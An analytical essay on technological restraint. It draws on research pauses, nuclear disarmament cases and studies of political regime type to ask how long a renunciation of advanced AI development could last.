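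Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2014 kept Assad from using them during the rest of the civil war, but the inspectors could not finish the work until Syria had a government that wanted them to.

### Four pauses in research

Scientists who suspend research resemble AI developers more closely than governments do. They compete to be first, many work in different countries, and usually none can stop the others.

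| | Who could have broken the pause | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding of fission results, 1940 | Any physicist with results to publish | About five years, the last three under government control | An official American account, published after the atomic bombing of Japan |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Any laboratory with the technique | Seven months | Agreement on safety rules at Asilomar |
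| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Laboratories with private or foreign money | Three years and two months | A new procedure for reviewing each project |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet, but many laboratories if the technology matures | Nearly two years so far | Still in force |

**Nuclear fission.** In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish evidence that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which could split further atoms in a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Within days of its April paper, two German scientists wrote to their country's war ministry about a possible new explosive.

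A second attempt in 1940 worked better because war had begun and the journals took part. Editors in the United States sent papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, and authors agreed to delay publication. One withheld result showed that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured less pure graphite and judged it unsuitable. The German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians dispute how much this set the programme back.

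In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed why and urged Stalin to build a bomb. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on a subject could alert its rivals in the same way.

**Recombinant DNA.** By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that July asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from tumour viruses. They feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

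Researchers generally respected the pause. They gave up little by doing so, because it covered only a few kinds of experiment and they expected it to end soon. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required better containment for riskier experiments and still prohibited the most dangerous ones. The US authorities relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than feared.

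The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union was then building a secret biological weapons programme around the technique, so the scientists most likely to use it for harm were not part of the agreement.

**Gain-of-function research** makes a pathogen more transmissible or deadly, often to learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011 two teams reported versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to a year.

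In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The government had chosen to limit its own funding, but scientists who lost grants had not chosen to stop. Laboratories abroad could continue, as could American ones with private money. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing proposals individually. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

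**Mirror bacteria.** Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things generally use only one. For example, they build proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop it.

On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to work on creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. They were therefore renouncing a capability that nobody yet had, at a time when each laboratory would give up relatively little by stopping.

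The pause has gained support but is not legally binding. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to make mirror organisms (ECOticias). In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could later lead to regulation.

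The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Some biologists are developing mirror proteins, which could make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body. Others are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Combining the two lines of research could produce a mirror cell. The pause will be harder to maintain once a laboratory is one step away from making one and that step is widely understood.

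### How common is restraint?

A few well-known cases cannot show how often people give up a promising technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a working list of about 160 candidate cases, all publicly documented, in which someone delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. The list, which he draws on in an essay in Verfassungsblog, includes weather control, radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas thinks many of the cases need further study.

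Maas looked for cases of restraint, so his list cannot show how common restraint is. If all 160 cases are genuine, people held back half the time if they considered 320 comparable technologies, but only 1% of the time if they considered 16,000. Nobody has counted the technologies that people went ahead with despite similar doubts. Maas points out that unrecorded decisions not to build something are missing too, so the true number of cases could be much higher than 160. The cases are also not independent, since a single treaty or alliance may have ended several nuclear programmes that are counted as separate successes.

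Some entries are doubtful for other reasons. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but the government kept guns and licensed others to use them. He also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to reflect radio signals off a belt of copper needles in space, but the United States put the needles into orbit in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. Electric cars lost to petrol ones in the early twentieth century partly because of fashion, as Maas says, but also because of their short range.

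The "possibility principle" of the social scientists James Mahoney and Gary Goertz could rule out some of these cases. As *Negative Case Selection* describes it, a study of why something did not happen should include only cases where it could have happened. Maas's cases include the US military's cancellation in the early 1990s of a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". The principle would exclude this case because computers were then far too weak for anything like today's AI, but it would keep the case of the American biological arsenal, which already existed.

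AI Impacts, a research group, runs a smaller project that estimates the value of what people gave up, which helps distinguish restraint from lack of interest. It has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that using such trials against COVID-19 could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives, which, if correct, means that restraint can also do great harm.

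Maas's list shows that people have sometimes held back from technologies that others thought inevitable, but he is cautious about applying this to AI. He argues that restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it could make money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI developers can sell each improved model while developing the next, and several of them are competing to do so.

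## What makes a renunciation last

The two measures of a decision's durability are how long it stands and how long it would take to reverse, and they can differ widely. South Africa has gone without nuclear weapons for 35 years, while biologists kept up their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA for only seven months. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for nine weeks but could have released it at any point in that time. South Africa would probably need years to rebuild its arsenal because it closed its enrichment plant.

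Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly separates a state's intent to reverse disarmament from its capacity to do so. He accepts that a sufficiently determined state can probably rearm. But rearming slowly gives other countries time to notice and react. If they had a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret rebuilding effort, they would have a 76% chance of discovering a four-year effort before it succeeded, but only a 9% chance for a three-month one.

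A government may be more willing to give up a weapon if it knows it could rebuild it in an emergency, so steps that slow rebuilding can make it less willing to give the weapon up. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of six arms control agreements and initiatives, found that the more flexible ones lasted longer. But six varied cases cannot establish a general rule, and states may allow each other more flexibility when they already get on well, which could also explain why those arrangements lasted.

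### Protection, trade, reputation and law

A country has less reason to want a weapon when a threat recedes or an ally promises to defend it. In 1963, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara forecast that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making adviser Longview Philanthropy, recalls the forecast in the online magazine Asterisk. Four of the eight built nuclear weapons at some point, and of the other four, only Sweden lacked an American promise of protection.

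Britain and France built their own bombs even though they belonged to NATO. French leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris. A security guarantee works only while the protected country believes it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that major powers have been unwilling to rely on coalitions of weaker states instead of their own weapons.

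The political scientist Etel Solingen attributes nuclear renunciation to domestic politics. In her account, leaders whose supporters profit from exports and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because a weapons programme would bring sanctions and frighten investors. Leaders who depend on protected industries and the army have less to lose. South Korea and Taiwan fit this account well, since both were growing rich on exports when they dropped their programmes, though American pressure also helps to explain their decisions. India fits less well, because it began opening its economy in 1991 and still tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

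The political scientist Maria Rost Rublee argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) changed what governments wanted as well as what they could do without penalty. Once a country sees itself as a responsible member of the international community, a bomb no longer fits its self-image. Japan may be the best example, because it has the plutonium and the engineers to build a weapon fairly quickly but has chosen for decades not to. Japan also has American protection, so it is hard to tell how much of its restraint comes from the norm. North Korea, whose leaders had little international standing to lose, joined the NPT in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

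The strongest norms make reversal almost unthinkable. Ritchie compares such a norm to the stigma against slavery, which Britain could in theory make legal again. But norms this strong usually form only after there are visible victims. Robichaud notes that the taboo on nuclear weapons formed after people learned what the bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

A treaty turns a decision into an obligation, and inspections can give warning that a government is going back on it. The NPT has held up well, with one withdrawal in more than 50 years. However, like most arms control treaties, it has a clause that lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea cited this clause when it left. The United States used equivalent clauses to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, giving notice in 2001, and a treaty on medium-range missiles in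 2019. In each case, the departing government decided for itself whether events were extraordinary enough.

### Can a weapon be uninvented?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a nuclear weapon, like riding a bicycle, depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and, unlike explicit knowledge, cannot fully write down for others to copy. If design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, anyone who later wanted the bomb would partly have to reinvent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore think it is largely wrong to say, as people often do, that the bomb cannot be uninvented because the knowledge of how to build it will always exist.

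The first atomic bomb was much harder to design than physicists had expected. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy, but the laboratory came to need several thousand staff. Copying the bomb was hard too. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

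Later nuclear weapons programmes could buy much of their equipment. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how Iraq acquired furnaces for casting uranium, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs. After some 15 years it still had no practical bomb design, largely because it lacked skilled people. Pakistan reportedly received plans for a bomb China had already tested, but still needed several years to master the technique.

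These delays are weaker evidence than they first appear, because nearly all these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. MacKenzie concedes that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The American designers he interviewed, who insisted that computer programs could not replace their judgement, may also have wanted to discourage a ban on nuclear testing. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge.

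An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They succeeded on paper, but they did not have to cast or machine any metal, and much of the tacit skill lies in that kind of work.

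New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that building nuclear weapons again would be "vastly easier that second time", because everyone knows it is possible and many people understand the basics. MacKenzie accepts much of this. He adds that a new programme could draw on skills from the nuclear power industry, and that someone who obtained the material illicitly might settle for a crude device. Tacit skill also seems to matter less after the first bomb. Of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three did so faster than the Americans had.

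"Uninvented" is therefore too strong a word. MacKenzie's more modest claim, that the need for tacit skill acts like friction, is much easier to defend. Losing the skill makes rebuilding take longer, which helps if other countries are watching and willing to act, but it doesn't stop a government from changing its mind. The delay also depends on the skill disappearing everywhere the country might recruit, because a country that disarms alone could hire designers from countries that still train them.

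Skills can decay without any decision to disarm. Ritchie describes how, in the 1990s, senior American officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, careers in the field became less attractive, and experienced people left the weapons laboratories. The government intervened because it wanted to keep its arsenal. Ritchie draws on a distinction between weak decline, in which a country stops making something but keeps the parts, people and institutions, and strong decline, in which these are gone or no longer fit together. The American programme did not go beyond weak decline. A government that wants its renunciation to last would have to let the decline continue, or hasten it by closing laboratories and moving their staff to other work.

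### Giving up a weapon without a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is only an apparent exception, because its members already had better weapons. British analysts thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb".

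Two other apparent exceptions covered technology that did not yet work well. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited putting nuclear weapons into orbit, where they offered little military advantage, and left countries free to develop space weapons on the ground. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that would have wasted a lot of money without changing the strategic balance. The United States withdrew when such defences began to look workable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also list arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no counterexample among them.

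This is a serious warning for anyone who expects the United States and China to renounce advanced AI. However, there have been few real tests, and nobody has counted them. If major powers had ten serious opportunities to give up such a technology and took none, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50 opportunities, the upper limit would be about 6%.

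Hindsight can also make an abandoned technology look less promising than it was, as Maas warned. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads. This weakens the claim that biological weapons had no value and shows that having a substitute does not ensure restraint.

The end of nuclear testing suggests that states can renounce a practice before a substitute is ready. The United States, Russia and Britain stopped explosive tests in the early 1990s, although designers relied on them to develop new warheads and check old ones. Ritchie notes that governments had to create new programmes to maintain warheads without tests. Computer simulation has replaced some of what testing provided, but designers had reason to worry about losing tests. During an earlier three-year pause that began in 1958, they came to trust their computer programs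 more as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

Some AI capabilities are easier to substitute for than others. A human officer can decide whether to launch a nuclear missile, so China and the United States could promise to keep that decision from machines without giving up much. A company can leave virology out of a chatbot and give biologists a specialised tool. But only another advanced model can do the work of an advanced general model. The most promising substitute would be a model that is about as capable and reliably does what its developers intend. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that developers who learn to build such systems may see little reason to take extra risks for modest gains in capability.

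### Which conditions carry over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies have civilian and military uses, strategic importance and the potential for enormous harm. The works also list large differences: AI is software, it advances faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks.

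Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because it provides concepts and lessons from approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, which favours this conclusion. The differences matter more for judging how long restraint will last, because several of the conditions depend on physical features of the bomb.

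| Condition | How well it carries over to AI |
|---|---|
| Reduced threat or a protector | Fairly well for small countries that can use an ally's models, but poorly for the United States and China |
| A substitute | Well for narrow abilities, but poorly for general ones |
| Gains from open trade | Mostly reversed, because AI is itself a valuable export |
| Norms and self-image | Weakly so far, with no agreement on which systems are unacceptable |
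| Loss of materials and skill | Poorly for models that exist, better for models nobody has trained |
| Law and inspection | Better for companies, which courts can fine, than for states |

Loss of skill does much less to make a renunciation last in AI, because training stores skill in the weights. A model learns to find software flaws from examples, and its developers could not write down everything it has learned. A person's tacit knowledge of this kind would be lost at retirement, but the model's is kept in a file that will work as well after 20 years as on the first day, provided that somebody can still run it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies better to the engineers who know how to train the model. Even their skill may be partly preserved in models, since Anthropic already uses Claude to write most of its code. A developer that deleted one dangerous model could use another to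 help rebuild it.

The cost of rebuilding also falls faster than it did for nuclear weapons. McNamara warned in a 1963 study that the bomb might become two to five times cheaper. The slowest rate Barnett cites for AI is a threefold fall each year in the computing needed for a given ability, which amounts to a fivefold reduction in about 18 months. But McNamara's forecast of widespread proliferation failed, even though many more countries could eventually afford a bomb. Lower costs let more people build something, and the other conditions influence whether they do.

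In AI, those conditions have to withstand a more persistent temptation. A country either has a working bomb or does not, and once it can retaliate after any attack, additional warheads add little. This made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to cut their arsenals. With AI, each improvement brings more customers and perhaps more military power, and nobody knows whether the gains will level off. Because the gains are gradual, developers can give up the next small step without giving up everything they have, but they can also pass a limit in steps too small to cause alarm.

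The large civilian value of AI makes renunciation even harder. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could keep nuclear power, but the same AI model may both tutor children and attack computer networks, so giving it up means losing both uses. Those who agree not to have their own model can still benefit from using one remotely, but the owner of that model still has it.

The need for chips, electricity and expert staff favours restraint. In 2024 only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Robichaud notes that outsiders can locate and observe the data centres used to train the largest models. Hatz reports that many researchers therefore treat advanced chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium. The comparison is imperfect because chips give off no radiation that would reveal them, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the release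 of trained weights.

Scarce resources limit training a model far more than using one, so a decision never to train a dangerous model will probably last longer than a decision to withhold or delete it. This supports Barnett's advice to prevent such training instead of relying on deletion.

Even a limit on training may weaken with time, because developers that were behind can catch up while the leaders wait. Each developer that reaches the limit makes it more likely that somebody will break it, as with the release of weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise this as an objection to any cap on AI development, and suggest that a single organisation with a large lead might be safer. But that organisation would hold enormous power, and the others would have to trust it.

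### If every possible technology is eventually built

Sam Altman said in 2019, paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, that "technology happens because it is possible." The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful version. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that knowledge accumulates, tools improve and costs fall, so more and more people become able to develop a given capability, and over a long enough period one of them will.

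Robichaud replies that "the possible is not inevitable", since only nine countries have nuclear weapons although many more could have built them. This is a good answer to the claim that every technology must spread, but it does not refute Bostrom's conjecture, which requires only that somebody obtains the capability, as the United States did in 1945. A technology that nobody ever built would be a better counterexample, but Bostrom sets no deadline, so supporters can always say that mirror bacteria or a ten-gigaton bomb will come later. The conjecture is therefore almost impossible to disprove by waiting, and a developer who expects to be around for decades rather than centuries can learn little from it about that period.

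Temporary restraint can be worthwhile even if the conjecture is true. It can change the order in which technologies arrive, so that vaccines come before an engineered disease, or software patches before a model that writes exploits. Bostrom calls the deliberate use of this effect differential technological development. Suppose releasing a technology today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety work lowers the risk by one percentage point. A five-year delay would halve the risk. Without the safety work, the risk would still be 10%, and the delay would have postponed both the danger and the benefits by five years.

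A pause in training can make later progress more abrupt. If chips and training methods together became three times as effective each year during a three-year pause, a developer could then train a model with 27 times as much effective computing for the same money. Society would face one large jump instead of a series of small improvements. The jump would probably be smaller in practice, because a pause would also slow research into better training methods, and developers could resume in stages.

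## Whether political regime type explains restraint

Two countries facing the same threat may make different decisions about a weapon if one government answers to voters and the other does not. Political scientists use the term regime type for how a country's rulers gain power and who can constrain them. In a democracy, voters can remove the government in competitive elections. In a dictatorship they cannot, though a ruling party or the army may be able to. In a personalist regime, such as Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, one leader makes decisions largely unconstrained by a party, the army or other institutions.

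### Rival expectations

The usual reason to expect restraint from democracies is that voters pay for weapons programmes and may prefer to spend the money on something else. Open debate also lets opponents of a weapon organise, and a free press and an active parliament make it harder for a few officers and scientists to build one unnoticed.

But voters may want the weapon. Polls found overwhelming approval of India's nuclear tests in 1998. Britain's Labour Party fought the elections of 1983 and 1987 on a promise to give up the country's nuclear weapons, lost both, and dropped the promise in 1989, though the party had other problems too. Laboratories, arms companies and the towns that depend on them can also lobby to keep a programme going.

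A dictator has fewer people to persuade, so he may find it easier to abandon a programme on which the country has spent heavily, but he can restart it just as easily.

Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that personalist rulers may have a special reason to want the bomb. They often fear their own generals. Saddam Hussein restricted communication even between senior Iraqi officers, which made a coup harder but also made the army worse at fighting. A nuclear programme offers such a ruler military power that depends on scientists instead of soldiers. The finished weapon may also deter foreign governments from overthrowing him, and nobody at home can veto the cost. But some research suggests that sanctions destabilise personalist rulers more than other dictators, because personalist rulers depend on money from abroad to pay their supporters. The threat of sanctions would therefore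 give them a stronger reason to stop.

### Which regimes start nuclear programmes

Early statistical studies of nuclear proliferation found little sign that democracy made a difference. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) followed countries through the stages of exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. They found that proliferation was strongly linked to economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great power's protection and low integration into the world economy, but that democracy had no clear effect. Jo and Gartzke (2007) also found that democracy had a negligible effect.

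Way and Weeks suspected that these studies had missed something by treating all dictatorships alike. To identify personalist regimes, they asked questions such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the ruling party's top committee merely approved his decisions. In the 2012 draft of their article, which covers 1946 to 2009, personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons in 7% of their years in power and other regimes in 2.1%. When they used Jo and Gartzke's dates for the programmes instead, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%.

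Personalist regimes could differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with how they are run, so Way and Weeks adjusted for wealth, military and industrial resources, and the number of neighbouring countries, a rough measure of threat. They did not adjust for wars or alliances in their main estimates, because a dictator's own behaviour affects both. Adjusting for them could hide part of the regime's effect, just as comparing only people with the same job would hide part of education's effect on earnings.

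In one of these estimates, a personalist regime's odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five times those of another regime in the same position. If the other regime had a 2% chance in a given year, the personalist one would have about a 9% chance. But the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 20 times the odds, so the effect could be slight or very large.

These figures include every year of pursuit, so a slow programme counts as many decisions. Libya alone contributes more than 30 years. Way and Weeks also estimated the chance that a regime would start a programme in a given year, and found that personalist regimes were about 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely to do so. This is a fairer test of which regimes start programmes, but it relies on only 17 programmes by one count and 15 by the other. Their simplest estimate is 2.5 times, with a confidence interval from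 about 0.9 to 6.7, which includes no effect.

With so few programmes, reclassifying one country can change the result a great deal. If personalist regimes made up 15% of all the years studied and started 5 of 17 programmes, they would have started programmes at 2.4 times the rate of other regimes. Reclassifying one of the five would lower this to 1.7, and adding one would raise it to 3.1. Some real classifications are debatable. Way and Weeks count Mao's China and Stalin's Soviet Union as personalist, while Barbara Geddes, whose data they used, classifies both as single-party regimes. Way and Weeks's main result still held when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

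Way and Weeks found no significant difference between democracies and the remaining dictatorships. This suggests that elections matter less than whether anyone near the leader can refuse him, and a politburo or military junta may be able to refuse him about as well as a parliament can.

### Leaders who had been rebels

A leader's past may matter more than the type of regime he leads. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. They expected former rebels to value national independence, distrust allies' promises and accept large risks. Mao fits this description well. He said other countries would not take China seriously without nuclear weapons.

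In the main estimate, a leader who had been a rebel had about a 25% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4% for a leader in the same circumstances who had not. Both figures are for the start of a leader's time in office. Over the whole sample, leaders pursued nuclear weapons in only 3.1% of years.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz define a rebel as anyone who had tried to overthrow a government, including a foreign occupier, so Charles de Gaulle and six other French leaders count. Their list of 41 leaders who pursued nuclear weapons includes 29 former rebels, but 14 of these came from France and Yugoslavia, where the generation that had resisted the Germans later governed. The evidence is therefore less varied than the number of leaders suggests, although the result held when they excluded the French leaders.

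With personalist regimes added to the analysis, former rebels still had about seven times the odds of other leaders. Personalist regimes had about three times the odds of other regimes, but that estimate was not statistically significant at the usual level. Some of the apparent effect of personalist rule may therefore come from the kind of person who becomes a personalist ruler.

A leader's rebel past seems to explain less about stopping a programme. Gaddafi and South Korea's Park Chung-hee had both seized power in coups, and each gave up a programme begun under his own rule. F. W. de Klerk and the first leaders of independent Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had never been rebels, which fits the theory better, but they faced very different circumstances.

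### Why starting and stopping need separate evidence

Only countries that have started a programme can abandon one, and those countries are not a random sample. Suppose 20 of 100 personalist regimes start a programme and 15 of them later drop it, while 5 of 100 democracies start one and 1 drops it. The personalist regimes would be four times as likely to start, but also more likely to stop once they had started (75% against 20%). This could happen if dictators begin programmes on a whim, while democracies begin only when most of the country is convinced. It is equally possible that personalist regimes are less likely to stop, and studies of which countries start programmes cannot show which is true.

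Mehta (2014) calculated in *Deproliferation Dynamics* that nearly three times as many states had stopped nuclear weapons activity since 1945 as had continued it. Political and military rewards were associated with a higher chance of stopping, while sanctions and force may have lowered it.

The same condition can also promote proliferation at one stage and reduce it at another. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, found that being able to build a weapon quickly made states more likely to pursue the bomb but also more likely to give up a programme, since they could easily restart it. International rules against proliferation discouraged states from starting a programme but made those that already had one less likely to stop.

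*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) examines how states with active nuclear programmes responded to other countries' policies. States with agreements for help with civilian nuclear power scaled back their programmes in 12% of years, and states without them in 5%. States under nuclear sanctions did so in 6% of years, and other states in 9%. After adjustment for other policies, the difference for power agreements remained, but the difference for sanctions did not. However, countries may offer power agreements mainly to governments that are already willing to bargain. Petrovics also counts temporary closures as scaling back, such as Iran's 2003 freeze, which Iran reversed two years later.

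None of this research settles whether democracies give up programmes more readily. Petrovics leaves regime type out of the main estimates, and Mehta, like Mattiacci and Jones, concentrates on bargaining and costs.

Outside pressure complicates the question because other countries treat democracies and dictatorships differently. Shymanska (2018), in *Regime type and US response to nuclear weapons programs*, argues that the United States tends to coerce undemocratic countries that have nuclear weapons but not its democratic partners. If so, a dictatorship might stop because of US threats, while a democracy that faced no threats kept its weapons. A simple comparison would then make dictatorships look more restrained than they are.

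### Six abandoned programmes

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and its military leaders asked for them in the 1950s. In 1957 slightly more Swedes favoured the bomb than opposed it. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against it. Parliament postponed the decision in 1958 and allowed only research on protection against nuclear attack. By the time Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, most of the public opposed the bomb, and many officers feared it would use up the money for aircraft and tanks. Sweden is the best example of open debate leading to restraint, though the debate took more than ten years and cost helped decide it.

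**Switzerland** was just as democratic, but its voters did not demand restraint. The government said in 1958 that the army needed the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones. In 1962 the all-male electorate rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by 65% to 35%, and a year later it refused to require a referendum before the country acquired any. The programme never got far beyond studies. A scandal over the cost of new fighter jets damaged confidence in the defence ministry, and Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969.

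Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule, and both worked secretly on enriching uranium in the late 1970s. Argentina returned to elected government in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1990 the two countries jointly renounced nuclear weapons.

The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil began to ease before either country returned to democracy, which weakens the case that democracy caused their restraint. Their military governments settled a dispute over river dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Brazil's armed forces then continued their secret nuclear work for several years under a civilian president. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) quotes Maximiano da Fonseca, navy minister under military rule, as saying that building a bomb "would be stupid. We have no threats." If even an admiral thought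 so, the elected presidents had little to give up. Experts also disagree about whether Argentina had a weapons programme at all. Singh and Way's updated dates include one from 1978 to 1990, while Jo and Gartzke's do not.

**South Korea** started its nuclear weapons programme around 1970, when the United States was withdrawing some 20,000 troops. President Park tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole alliance. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase early in 1976. Park had to consult almost nobody, so he could reverse course quickly, but he did so because he needed American protection. South Korea is now a democracy, and its government has kept to the treaty even though a poll published in 2022 found that 71% of the public wanted nuclear weapons.

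**Taiwan** began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and shut most of it down under American pressure in 1977. It tried again about ten years later. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been working for the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence, and the US government made Taiwan close the reactor involved. One party had ruled throughout, so regime type cannot explain why Taiwan stopped, restarted and stopped again.

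### Comparing the cases

The table adds the countries whose nuclear disarmament is already familiar. The descriptions of regimes are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| | Main decision to stop | Regime at the time | Pressure or reward from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1968 | Democracy | Little |
| Switzerland | 1969 | Democracy | Little |
| Argentina | 1990 | Democracy, seven years after military rule | Limits on nuclear imports |
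| Brazil | 1990 | Democracy, five years after military rule | Limits on nuclear imports |
| South Korea | 1975–76 | Dictatorship, arguably personalist | American threat to the alliance |
| Taiwan | 1977 and 1988 | One-party dictatorship, starting to open up by 1988 | Strong American pressure |
| South Africa | 1989–90 | Elections for the white minority only | Sanctions, mostly over apartheid |
| Belarus | 1993 | New state with a parliament elected under Soviet rule | American money and assurances |
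| Kazakhstan | 1994 | Dictatorship, arguably personalist | American money and assurances |
| Ukraine | 1994 | New democracy | Pressure, fuel, money and assurances |
| Libya | 2003 | Personalist dictatorship | Sanctions and fear of force |

By this count, five democracies, four dictatorships and two regimes in between gave up nuclear weapons or the pursuit of them. Of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today, the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel are democracies. Russia, China and North Korea are dictatorships, and Pakistan has alternated between elected and military governments. Across both groups, five of the ten democracies (50%) and four of the seven dictatorships (57%) gave up the weapons or their pursuit. Reclassifying a single dictatorship as a democracy could make the democracies' share the larger one.

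This simple count gives Switzerland's studies the same weight as Britain's arsenal. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons of their own, and only South Africa has given them up. None of the five full democracies among them has done so. When Britain's House of Commons held an open vote in 2016 on replacing its missile submarines, it approved the replacement by 472 to 117. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* points out that Britain and France are hardly in more danger than dozens of countries that never built a bomb.

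The article attributes such persistence partly to jobs, contracts and government departments that depend on the weapons, and partly to a public belief that the country needs them. Democracy can strengthen both, because workers vote and politicians defend the weapons in public for decades. Some South African weapons scientists resisted disarmament, but the arsenal was secret, so no party had ever told voters that the weapons kept them safe.

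A change of regime seems to matter more than the type of regime. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* notes that South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all disarmed during political upheaval, and that Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear weapons within a few years of the end of military rule. New leaders may feel less committed to their predecessors' weapons and more eager for acceptance abroad. A Ukrainian official described disarming as "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations." But Russia went through the same upheaval as Ukraine and kept its weapons, and Pakistan kept its programme when elected government returned in 1988. Sweden, Switzerland and Libya gave up their programmes without a change of regime.

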